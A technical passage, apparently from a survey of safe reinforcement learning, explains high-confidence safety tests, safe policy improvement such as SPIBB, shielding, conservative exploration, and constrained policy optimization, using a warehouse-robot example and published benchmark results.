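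Two design choices made this possible with so little data. First, the algorithm chose among probability distributions over calculator settings, and one randomly drawn setting applied for the whole day. The importance weight is therefore a single ratio instead of a product over the day's decisions. Second, the list of candidate distributions was short and fixed, so the researchers used the union bound instead of splitting the data.

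The algorithm used Student's t-test, so its guarantee was approximate. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms quasi-Seldonian. They present the experiment as a proof of principle, not as a treatment ready for patients.

### The data still have to come from somewhere

A safety test does not limit the harm done while the log is being collected, and reweighting can require risky behaviour during collection. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) assume that the old policy gives every action in every state some minimum probability. A warehouse robot's old policy would therefore need to have some chance of accelerating towards a person.

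A weaker assumption avoids this. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, require only that the old policy has some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Engineers can then exclude dangerous actions from both policies, but they have to know which actions are dangerous before they collect any data, and the safety test does not help them identify those actions.

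### When the environment changes

The guarantee also assumes that the environment does not change. In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) consider a warehouse where engineers control only one of several robots. Their method infers from the log how the other robots behave and tests each of ℓ candidate policies at δ/ℓ. It assumes that the other robots will not change their policies, even in response to the new one, so a software update to those robots could invalidate the result.

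Chandak and colleagues replaced the assumption of a constant environment with one of smooth change. Their method, called SPIN, treats a policy's performance as a time series:

1. For each past run, importance sampling estimates the return that the candidate would have had at that time.
2. Regression fits a smooth curve to these estimates and extends it to a future run.
3. To measure the uncertainty, the method randomly flips the signs of the estimates' deviations from the curve, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. This technique is the wild bootstrap.
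4. The old policy's future return is also unknown, so the method forecasts it in the same way. The candidate replaces the old policy only if its lower bound exceeds the old policy's upper bound, with each bound computed at δ/2.

Chandak and colleagues proved that the assumption that the environment changes slowly is too weak to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the return cannot exceed 100, but a shift of just 0.001 in the transition probabilities between consecutive runs can change it by almost 10. They therefore assume directly that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend.

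A test of SPIN used a simulated recommender system whose users' interests vary seasonally, and set δ = 0.05. It compared SPIN with two other methods. One had a safety test but assumed a constant environment, and the other forecast future performance but had no safety test.

| Speed of change | SPIN: violations, gain | Constant-environment test: violations, gain | Forecast without a test: violations, gain |
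|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0%, 0.62 | 0%, 0.85 | 9.4%, 0.73 |
| 1 | 4.7%, 0.28 | 19.8%, 0.12 | 37.6%, 0.22 |
| 2 | 6.4%, 0.21 | 15.3%, 0.07 | 40.2%, 0.16 |
| 3 | 6.6%, 0.18 | 11.9%, 0.07 | 38.6%, 0.19 |

A violation means the chosen policy performed worse than the old one, and the gain is the average improvement over the old policy. The test that assumes a constant environment failed most often when the environment changed most slowly. Slow change is hard to distinguish from no change, whereas fast change makes the estimates so variable that this test rarely approves a new policy. When the environment didn't change, SPIN's caution made its gain somewhat smaller.

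SPIN's violation rates slightly exceeded 5% at the two higher speeds. Its intervals have their stated coverage only in the limit of unlimited data, and it reuses test data to save runs. It also requires that performance never jump and that the agent's actions don't cause the environment to change. Gradual wear on the robot's motors might meet these conditions, but a broken wheel or a new sensor would not. A 2022 paper by Chandak and colleagues, listed on Thomas's home page, *Philip S. Thomas*, is about evaluating policies when an agent's actions do change the environment.

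### When the records are false

Ozisik and Thomas examined what happens when some of the test data are wrong. They considered an attacker who adds k fabricated runs to a log of n real ones so that a bad policy passes. The most damaging run combines the highest possible return with the largest possible importance weight. A faulty sensor or careless transcription could have the same effect.

In the robot example, the old policy turns left at a junction half the time and the new policy would do so 60% of the time. Suppose each shift has 100 junctions, and a stuck sensor records one shift as 100 left turns and the maximum number of deliveries. That shift's weight is about 83 million. Under weighted importance sampling, it outweighs 1,000 genuine shifts, so the estimate is almost exactly 1 on a scale where the maximum return is 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound of about 0.96,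 however bad the new policy is.

Plain importance sampling is harder to corrupt in this way because its bound also subtracts an amount proportional to the largest possible weight. Even so, adding about 40 such shifts to the 1,000 would be enough.

Ozisik and Thomas's remedy is to cap the importance weights at a value c. With plain importance sampling and Hoeffding's inequality, k false runs can then raise the lower bound by at most

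α = c [ √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) − √( ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k) ) + k/(n + k) ].

If the test also raises its threshold by α, the original guarantee holds despite the false records. For 1,000 shifts, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the cap is about 49 if one record may be false and about 5 if ten may be. A low cap removes much of a good policy's estimated return, so protecting against more false records makes the policy harder to approve. The user must also know an upper limit on the number of false records.

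According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020), the reviewers supported publication. The meta-review suggested telling casual readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace a field's own safety requirements. A diabetes treatment, for example, would still need medical oversight.

### The cost of refusing

A test that rarely approves bad policies may also reject most good ones. In the artificial résumé example, a Seldonian algorithm with exact bounds needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time. A version with approximate bounds needed about 10,000, and its error rate still stayed below δ. Results also depend on how the data are divided. When Chandak and colleagues gave the safety test a quarter of the data instead of half, SPIN's gain at speed 1 fell from 0.28 to 0.22.

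Refusing a candidate policy counts as safe by convention. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the same kind of test to language models, states this assumption. It is reasonable if the existing policy is acceptable. But if a robot running the existing policy hits a shelf twice a shift, each refusal lets those collisions continue, and they don't count as violations of the guarantee.

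"No Solution Found" also gives engineers little information about what to do next. The log may be too small, the search may have chosen a poor candidate, or no policy may be able to meet the threshold. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) proposes restricting an unsafe model's behaviour until it can be used, instead of rejecting the model.

### Finding a good policy or showing that none exists

*Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Li and Cheung, 2026) studies an agent that must either find a policy whose expected return is at least J_min or declare that none exists, and must be right with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent chooses which policies to run, rather than working from a fixed log, and stops when it has enough evidence.

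Their algorithm explores by following the policy that would be best in the most favourable environment still consistent with the data. If even this optimistic estimate of the policy's performance is below J_min with high enough confidence, the algorithm returns "None". If a policy looks good enough at a low level of confidence, the algorithm runs it repeatedly and uses only those new runs to confirm it. As in the 2015 method, the data used to choose a candidate are separate from the data used to test it.

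Let H be the number of steps in a run, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and Δ the distance between the best possible return and J_min. When a good policy exists, the expected number of runs is at most on the order of

H² ln(1/δ)/Δ² + (a term that grows with S, A and H, also divided by Δ²).

When no good policy exists, the leading term in the amount of data needed is H⁴SA ln(1/δ)/Δ². Greater confidence therefore requires much more data for the answer "None" than for a positive answer. A positive answer needs only one good policy, while "None" requires ruling out every policy, which means checking all the states and actions. Li and Cheung also proved that, in the hardest cases, any algorithm with this guarantee needs data at least proportional to HSA ln(1/δ)/Δ² to answer "None".

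The bound grows rapidly as the distance Δ shrinks. If the threshold is 50 deliveries a shift, the bound is about 100 times as large for a warehouse whose best policy achieves 51 as for one whose best policy achieves 60. Rémy Degenne and Wouter Koolen proved in 2019 that if the best policy achieves exactly 50, the expected number of runs is infinite for any algorithm with this guarantee, so the operator may never get an answer.

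In experiments with four states, two actions and eight-step runs, Li and Cheung's algorithm needed fewer runs than a method for finding a near-optimal policy, even though they gave the other method the true value of Δ. A good policy existed in every case, so the experiments did not measure how many runs the algorithm needs to return "None". The algorithm also has to run many untested policies before it returns an answer. A warehouse robot should do that exploration in a simulator or an empty test hall unless some other method keeps it safe.

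## Departing from a trusted policy only where data suffice

A safety test accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. But a log of shifts covers some decisions much better than others. It may show the robot taking the main aisle thousands of times and crossing the packing area only seven times. Methods for safe policy improvement therefore change a trusted baseline policy only where the log holds enough evidence.

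Let π_b be the baseline policy that produced the log. An algorithm achieves safe policy improvement if the policy π that it returns satisfies

Pr( J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is the loss that the user will tolerate and δ is the failure probability. If the baseline averages 50 deliveries a shift, ζ is 2 and δ is 0.05, the new policy must average at least 48 deliveries, with a probability of 95% over the data. This is a performance threshold set relative to the baseline. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gives the practical reason for it: the people responsible for a working system are unlikely to switch to a learned policy that might do considerably worse.

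### Baseline bootstrapping

In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow looked for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline across all environments consistent with the data. The baseline itself scores zero on this measure, so the best policy cannot do worse than the baseline if the true environment is among those considered. Finding that policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

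Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a simpler method, known as SPIBB. It has four steps:

1. Count how often each action a occurs in each state s of the log.
2. Estimate a model of the environment from the recorded frequencies.
3. Mark every state-action pair with a count below a threshold N as uncertain.
4. Find the policy with the highest return in the model, subject to one rule: each uncertain action keeps exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.

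In each state, the fourth step moves all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated return. Changing the policy in one state alters the estimates in others, so the algorithm repeats the step until nothing changes.

Suppose the log shows the robot at one junction 100 times, and N is 20. The estimated return is the number of deliveries the model predicts for the rest of the shift.

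| Action | Baseline probability | Count | Estimated return | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 0.5 | 52 | 30 | 0 |
| Side aisle | 0.4 | 41 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Packing area | 0.1 | 7 | 38 | 0.1 |

An algorithm that relied on the model everywhere would make the robot always cross the packing area, based on seven records. SPIBB keeps the probability of that action at 10% and moves the main aisle's probability to the side aisle, which raises the predicted return at this junction from 32 to 33.5. Raising N to 60 would make all three actions uncertain and leave the policy unchanged, while lowering it to 5 would make none of them uncertain, and the robot would always cross the packing area.

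The same rule limits what SPIBB can learn from a baseline that never varies. If the robot always took the main aisle, the other two actions would have a count of zero and a baseline probability of zero, so SPIBB would keep their probability at zero.

Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. If the packing area's estimated return were 20 instead of 38, the variant would stop crossing it, whereas standard SPIBB would still cross it 10% of the time. The variant has no proof of safety, though in most of their experiments it was safer than standard SPIBB, which has one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so the policy may move further from the baseline where the estimates are more certain.

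SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, which may be unknown when people made the recorded decisions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* that SPIBB can instead use probabilities estimated from the log, with little loss of performance.

### What the theorem promises

The proof for standard SPIBB starts from the well-sampled pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's transition probabilities for all of them are close to the true ones. Errors of that size can change a policy's return only by a limited amount, and the proof applies this limit to both the new policy and the baseline. The uncertain actions need no separate limit because the two policies use them in the same way. The result is

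ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] · √( (2/N) ln( 2SA·2^S / δ ) ) − [ Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b) ].

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor, V_max is the largest possible size of a return, and Ĵ is a policy's return in the estimated model. The first term allows for error in the model, and the second is the model's predicted improvement. If the predicted improvement exceeds the allowance for error, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real gain.

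For a fixed V_max, the formula's error term grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead. The data needed therefore grow with the square of that horizon, rather than exponentially as with importance sampling. However, the formula requires a Markov model with a finite set of states.

In practice the error term is enormous. Setting the predicted improvement to zero and solving for N gives

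N = [32V_max² / ζ²(1 − γ)²] · ln( 2SA·2^S / δ ).

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) considers a problem with four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and a tolerated loss of 0.1. With 100 states, the formula requires about 100 million records of a state-action pair before the policy may change there. If each robot made 1,000 decisions a shift, spread evenly over the 400 pairs, a fleet of 100 robots working three shifts a day would need about 365 years to collect the data.

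Laroche and colleagues mostly used values of N between 5 and 20. Their main test was a grid with 25 states and four actions, where returns lie between 0 and 1. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the error term is about 128, so the theorem guarantees only that the new policy's return is at most about 128 below the baseline's, which is true of every policy. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) report an allowed loss of about 2,895 in a simulated taxi problem with N = 200.

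The theorem behind SPIBB's guarantee is correct, but at the thresholds in use it does not rule out any outcome. The evidence for safety at those thresholds comes from repeated simulation. Researchers can generate thousands of logs, run the algorithm on each, measure the resulting policies in the true environment, and see which threshold N works. A warehouse operator has only one log and cannot check N this way. An operator who needs a stated level of confidence could use SPIBB to propose a policy and then test its safety on held-out data.

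### How the method performed

SPIBB performed well in simulations. On the grid, the baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues ran each algorithm on 100,000 randomly generated logs and measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%. Optimizing the estimated model without restriction improved on the baseline on average, but its worst policies were disastrous, at times even with large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large log might contain them only once or twice, and errors in the resulting estimates led the algorithm to choose bad actions. SPIBB with N = 20 stayed safe and came close to the best return on large logs.

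An algorithm that maximized the worst-case return did worse still. Its policies kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where data were most plentiful, instead of moving it toward the goal. Being pessimistic wherever data are scarce can produce a useless policy, whereas SPIBB falls back on a policy that already works.

The benefit depends on how good the trusted policy is. In randomly generated problems with 50 states, a poor baseline was easy to beat. Unrestricted optimization did best in that case, both on average and in safety, while SPIBB changed the baseline too little when data were scarce. When the baseline was close to the best possible policy, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses in their worst 1% of runs.

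Counting states doesn't work when a robot's position and speed vary continuously, because no exact state occurs twice. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues counted nearby states as partial matches and used a neural network to estimate returns. They trained on logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps. An ordinary network-based learner did worse than the baseline on average. With the SPIBB rule added, the learner beat the baseline on average with N as low as 1, and in the worst 10% of runs with N of at least 8.

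### Reducing the data needed

The formula contains the factor 2^S because an action might lead to any of the S states, and the proof has to allow for an error in the probability of every possible set of them. Wienhöft and colleagues removed this factor by treating each move as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot ended up at the first shelf and, if not, whether it ended up at the second. Each question has only two outcomes, so its probability is easier to bound. The questions together give the same probabilities as the original move and appear only in the proof, so the algorithm does not change. The logarithm becomes ln(8S²A²/δ), which changes the number of records needed per pair in the four-action problem as follows.

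| States | Original formula | Yes-or-no formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 million | 15 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million |

A further refinement lowers the requirement, but it is still more than 10 million with 100 states. The new bounds also allow a lower N without increasing ζ. On the grid, the refined version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as standard SPIBB needed.

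Knowledge about the environment allows larger reductions in the data needed. Engelen and colleagues assume that the user knows which state-action pairs share the same unknown probabilities. If the robot's wheels are equally likely to slip at every junction with the same floor, the agent can pool records from all these junctions into one estimate. Without using any data, the researchers also discard an action if its best possible outcome is worse than what the agent can guarantee by acting otherwise. Each technique reduced the data needed by up to two orders of magnitude in some of the five test problems and had no effect in others.

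With pooling, an error in the shared estimate affects every junction. In three of the problems, some of the policies fell below the baseline, and the losses were worse with pooling than with standard SPIBB. All the losses were within the allowed loss ζ, but in the taxi problem ζ was the 2,895 mentioned above. A higher N reduced the losses.

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different waste of data, which comes from separating the data used to choose a policy from the data used to test it. A company may want to raise one measure, such as customer retention, without letting others, such as cost, worsen beyond a set fraction of the baseline's value. Holding out test data makes the estimates from each part noisier, while a union bound over thousands of candidate policies makes the confidence bounds wide. SNPL uses all the data both to shortlist candidates and to test them. It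 adds random noise when shortlisting, so that no single record has much influence on which candidates are chosen. It then computes confidence bounds for the shortlisted policies at a stricter error level, to compensate for reusing the data.

The test used 2,949 policies for deciding which customers should receive text messages. With 12,000 records, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of runs, compared with at most 34% for splitting and for correcting over all candidates. It approved no unacceptable policy. However, SNPL does better only when there are many candidates and their effects are small relative to the noise. On artificial data with clearer effects and 2,500 candidates, it returned a new policy in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for correcting over all candidates. SNPL also handles only one-step decisions, so it could compare rules for choosing an aisle once per shift, but not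 policies that act at every junction.

### Paying for trials out of past earnings

None of these methods experiments, so they cannot learn about an action missing from the log. An agent that learns on the job can try new actions, provided that someone limits what the trials may cost. In *Conservative Bandits* (2016), Wu, Shariff, Lattimore and Szepesvári studied this for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the same options. They require that after every number of episodes n, with high probability,

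total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) · n · J(π_b),

where α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the agent may lose.

Suppose each hour of the robot's work is an episode, the baseline makes 10 deliveries an hour, and α is 5%. The robot's total must then never fall below 9.5 deliveries per hour worked. After 100 hours under the baseline, it has made 1,000 deliveries. It can then run five hours of trials that deliver nothing, because 105 hours require 997.5 deliveries. A sixth hour would raise the requirement to 1,007, which is more than it has made. In general, each trial that delivers nothing requires 19 baseline episodes at an allowed loss of 5%, and 99 at 1%.

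Because the agent does not know in advance which trials will be worthless, the algorithm picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, but uses a pessimistic estimate to check that total deliveries will stay high enough. It adds up lower confidence bounds on the deliveries from its choices so far and from the next trial. If the sum is below the required total, it uses the baseline for that episode. A new option starts with a lower bound of zero, so its first trials draw on the surplus the baseline has built up above the required total. Once the option's lower bound exceeds 9.5 deliveries an hour, trying it no longer uses up the surplus. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh, Lazaric and Pirotta, 2020) extends the idea to problems with many states, where the agent chooses between whole policies.

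This condition applies throughout learning, as an update constraint does, but to the running total rather than to each policy. A single policy may be as bad as the budget allows, and the budget keeps growing. After 10,000 hours under the baseline, the robot could spend 526 hours in a row delivering nothing. Like any threshold on deliveries alone, the budget does not limit collisions.

### When the baseline is unsafe

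Safe policy improvement and conservative exploration both measure safety against the baseline, so they can leave its collisions in place, as can a safety test that falls back on the existing policy. SPIBB can even preserve a known danger. If all seven recorded crossings of the packing area had ended in a collision, the standard algorithm would still cross it 10% of the time, as the baseline does, because it needs at least 20 records of an action before it changes that action's probability.

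Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by removing dangerous actions from the baseline before improving it. The user lists the unsafe states and the target states. The method uses the log to compute a range for each transition probability, with a margin of √( ln(2/δ_T) / 2n ) on either side of the estimate, where n is the number of records of that state and action and δ_T is the chance of error allowed for that range. Assuming the worst transition probabilities within these ranges, it then computes, for each action, the probability that the robot can still reach a target without entering an unsafe state. A shield excludes the action unless this probability exceeds 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk. The method divides the baseline's probability for excluded actions equally among the permitted ones,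 and SPIBB uses the resulting policy as its baseline.

With δ_T = 0.001, the margin is about 0.2 for 100 records and more than 1 for three records. The assessment of a rarely tried action therefore depends almost entirely on its worst possible outcome. In the packing area, if a crossing can end in a collision, seven records would usually be too few to keep the action.

Galesloot and colleagues compared methods with and without the shield on four problems, with N between 3 and 7 and 1,000 repetitions. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In the largest problem, a simplified Pac-Man game with 118,000 states, the average result of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every log size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, small logs produced shielded policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The baselines in these tests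 were poor, since at least half of their behaviour was random. A shield would have less to correct in a carefully designed policy.

The user must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but doesn't need to know how likely each transition is. The accepted risk θ was 20% in three of the problems. The shield applies this limit at each step without counting risks already taken. Suppose crossing the packing area carries a 1% chance of a collision and is otherwise harmless. Each crossing is within the 20% limit, but a robot that crosses 100 times in a shift has a 63% chance of at least one collision.

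## Limiting the expected cost of every policy update

A robot that learns on the warehouse floor uses each new policy immediately. An update constraint requires each policy to keep its expected cost within the limit, J_C(π_k) ≤ d. But the algorithm has to choose the next policy before the robot has used it. Importance sampling could estimate that policy's cost from earlier shifts, but the importance weights grow extremely large over long runs.

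Most methods that constrain policy updates keep each change small. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that estimates made under one policy predict the performance of another when the two visit similar states, as similar policies do.

### Mixing in a little of a new policy

Policy iteration is a basic learning algorithm that estimates the value of every action under the current policy and then switches, in every state, to the action with the highest estimate. The return never falls if the estimates are exact, but it can fall by up to 2γε/(1 − γ) if they are approximate, where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. If returns lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, this bound is 1.98, which is larger than any possible fall and so guarantees nothing.

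Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed conservative policy iteration, which moves only part of the way from the current policy π to the new one π′:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′.

Their analysis uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better the agent does by taking that action once and then following π than by following π throughout. Let G be the average advantage of π′'s actions over the states that π visits. Let ε now be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π′'s actions have in any one state. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and the largest reward per step, R, then

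J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ [α/(1 − γ)] · [ G − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ].

The first term is the estimated gain. The second penalizes the size of the policy change, because a robot that starts to act differently will reach places that π seldom visited, and G contains little information about them. For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α², so a small enough step always helps if G is positive.

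Kakade and Langford showed that α = (1 − γ)G/4R guarantees an improvement of at least G²/8R. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and G = 0.1, the robot would follow the new policy on one decision in 4,000, and the guaranteed improvement would be 0.00125. It would then need fresh data for the next step. The method also requires engineers to start the agent from a chosen range of states, which is easier in a simulator than in a warehouse.

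This need for data is why the algorithm left the policy unchanged in the 2015 gridworld test. Thomas and colleagues pointed out that its analysis was meant to show how the method scales to larger problems, not to give a practical guarantee of safety. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports more practical versions built into two common deep learning algorithms, DQN and DDPG. On classical control tasks, these versions kept their guaranteed lower bounds and performed at least as well as every baseline.

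### Constrained policy optimization

Conservative policy iteration protects the return but has no separate limit on cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied similar reasoning to both. Their algorithm, CPO, starts from an exact identity. Let A_C(s, a) be the cost advantage, which is the expected extra cost of taking action a once in state s and then following π. The change in expected cost is

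J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = [1/(1 − γ)] · E[ A_C(s, a) ],

where the states s are those that π′ visits and the actions a are those that π′ takes.

The algorithm has no data on the states that π′ will visit, so it uses the states that π visited instead. This gives a local model of the cost, which is accurate for small changes. Achiam and colleagues proved that its error is at most

[2γA_max/(1 − γ)²] × (the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities),

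where A_max is the largest expected cost advantage of π′'s actions in any state, ignoring its sign. A similar local model predicts the return.

Each CPO update maximizes the modelled return while keeping the modelled cost at or below d and the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old policies at or below the step limit η. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policies within the step limit form a trust region, where the algorithm relies on its local models. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a 2015 algorithm, makes the same kind of update without the cost limit.

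In practice, CPO works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the excess cost c = J_C(π_k) − d, the gradients g and b of the return and the cost with respect to the policy's parameters, and a matrix H that measures how quickly the action probabilities change.
3. Find the parameter change x that maximizes gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ η.
4. Shorten the step, if necessary, until the estimates from the recorded data satisfy both conditions.

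Suppose the robot's policy has two parameters, its speed and the clearance it keeps from shelves, scaled so that one update can move them a total distance of 1. Each unit of speed adds four deliveries and one collision per shift. Each unit of clearance removes three deliveries and one collision. The robot now averages 0.8 collisions per shift, and the limit is 1.

Without the limit, the best update raises speed by 0.8 and cuts clearance by 0.6. This adds five deliveries but raises collisions to 2.2. CPO also raises speed by 0.8, but it raises clearance by 0.6 instead of cutting it. This adds 1.4 deliveries and brings collisions to exactly 1.

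If the robot averaged three collisions, no update within the step limit could bring it down to one. CPO then makes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and moves as far as the step limit allows in the direction that reduces cost fastest:

x = −√( 2η / (bᵀH⁻¹b) ) · H⁻¹b.

In this example, the recovery step cuts collisions from 3 to about 1.6 and reduces deliveries by about five. The new policy is still over the limit, so at least one more shift of data will come from a policy that violates the constraint.

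### How much excess cost the theorem allows

The step limit also limits the average distance between the two policies, to at most √(η/2). Substituting this into the error bound gives the worst case after a CPO update:

J_C(π_k+1) ≤ d + √(2η) · γ · A_max / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, η = 0.01 and A_max = 1, the allowed excess is about 1,400. But if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. With the discount factor used in the experiments, 0.995, the allowed excess is about 5,600 and the largest possible total is 200. The cost limits d in those experiments were between 0.1 and 10.

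With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, η would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to reduce the excess to one collision, two million times smaller than the value in use. A smaller step may also reduce A_max, but not reliably. A_max is the maximum over all states, and the step limit applies only to the average over visited states, so the policy can still change completely in a state that the robot rarely visits.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that guarantees every constraint is met, provided that the first policy satisfies them and the estimates are exact. Like conservative policy iteration, it subtracts a penalty for distance from the current policy. They replaced the penalty with a trust region because the guaranteed update would take steps that are too small when γ is close to 1. CPO therefore approximates a safe algorithm, and experiments are needed to determine how well it keeps to the limit.

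### Penalty weights that rise and fall

Those experiments usually compare CPO with Lagrangian methods, which turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. The agent maximizes

J(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d ),

and after each update the algorithm changes the weight by

λ ← max( 0, λ + κ( J_C(π_k) − d ) ),

where κ sets how fast it adjusts. The weight rises while the cost is above d and falls while it is below. Many safe learning systems use this approach, including Safe RLHF, a method for training language models.

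Adjusting the penalty weight during training removes the need to guess it. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalties, policies trained with a weight of 1 had very high costs, and those trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

The drawback is that the weight reacts late. For example, the robot chooses between a fast aisle (60 deliveries, two collisions) and a slow one (40 deliveries, none), with a limit of one collision. The fast aisle yields ten more deliveries for each extra collision, so the robot should use it more when λ is below 10 and less when λ is above 10. Suppose each update changes the share of fast-aisle shifts by ten percentage points, and κ is 6.

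| Update | Fast-aisle shifts | Expected collisions | Penalty weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 90% | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 50% | 1.0 | 19.2 |
| 12 | 10% | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |

At update 8 the cost is exactly right, but the weight is nearly twice what it should be, so the robot then avoids the fast aisle almost entirely. By update 16 the weight is back at zero and the cycle starts again.

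Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, describe the same mechanism in deep learning agents. Once the policy is within the limit, the weight falls, and the reward dominates again and pushes the policy back out. They suggest that another cause may be poor value estimates for states inside the limit, if the agent has spent most of its training outside or close to it.

Achiam's 2021 dissertation, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treats setting the weight as a control problem. The ordinary rule responds only to the accumulated excess. A PID controller, the kind used in thermostats and cruise control, also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing. In the example, the weight would start to fall as soon as collisions did, instead of rising until they returned to the limit. Achiam found that this small change made training considerably more stable.

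### How good policies cancel bad ones

The robot averages exactly one collision per shift over the 16 updates of its cycle. Training therefore satisfied the limit on average, although seven of the 16 policies exceeded it.

This matters because researchers often report such averages. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. It counts every unsafe event, and a lower rate means less harm. But they acknowledge that a run with large oscillations can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that the steady one is clearly better.

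Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, use a measure that prevents this cancellation. Their cost regret adds up only the excesses:

Σ_k max( 0, J_C(π_k) − d ).

The robot's cycle has a cost regret of 3.2 collisions, and the policies below the limit do not reduce it. But within a single policy, shifts with few collisions can offset shifts with many, because J_C is an average. A policy that collides twice on half its shifts and never on the rest averages one collision per shift, so its cost regret is zero.

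### CPO against Lagrangian methods

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots, including the four-legged one and a humanoid. In one task, the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost whenever it left a narrower safe zone. In another, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. In all five combinations of robot and task, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it near there.

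The Lagrangian baseline used the same trust region and usually ended within the limit, but it exceeded the limit during training. The four-legged robot's cost rose sharply around update 350, when it learned to run and the penalty weight could not increase fast enough. Starting with a weight of 1,000 kept the simplest agent, a point mass, within the limit in both tasks but could greatly reduce its return.

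In four of the five combinations, CPO constrained a deliberately inflated cost, which included a learned prediction of whether the agent was about to enter an unsafe state. In a separate test with the true cost, CPO nearly satisfied the limit without this inflation and did better with it.

A larger comparison in 2019 found the opposite. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tasks in which one of three robots reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes boxes among hazards, fragile objects and moving obstacles. The layout changes randomly each episode, so the agent can't memorize a safe route. Each episode has 1,000 steps, and the limit was 25 unsafe steps per episode. The results below are averages over all 18 tasks at the end of training, relative to PPO, a standard algorithm with no constraint.

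| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it but earned much lower returns. Ray and colleagues state that this contradicts the result of the 2017 paper, which Achiam also co-wrote. They attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that the new tasks were harder. They had also left out the learned prediction of unsafe states. The comparison is limited because each method had only three training runs per task and the researchers tuned the settings by hand.

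The methods did worse with the hardest robot, a four-legged machine called Doggo, than their averages over the 18 tasks suggest. CPO's excess cost there was 7% higher than unconstrained PPO's. The Lagrangian methods kept Doggo close to the cost limit, but their returns were 0% and 5% of PPO's, so the robot did almost none of what it was trained to do.

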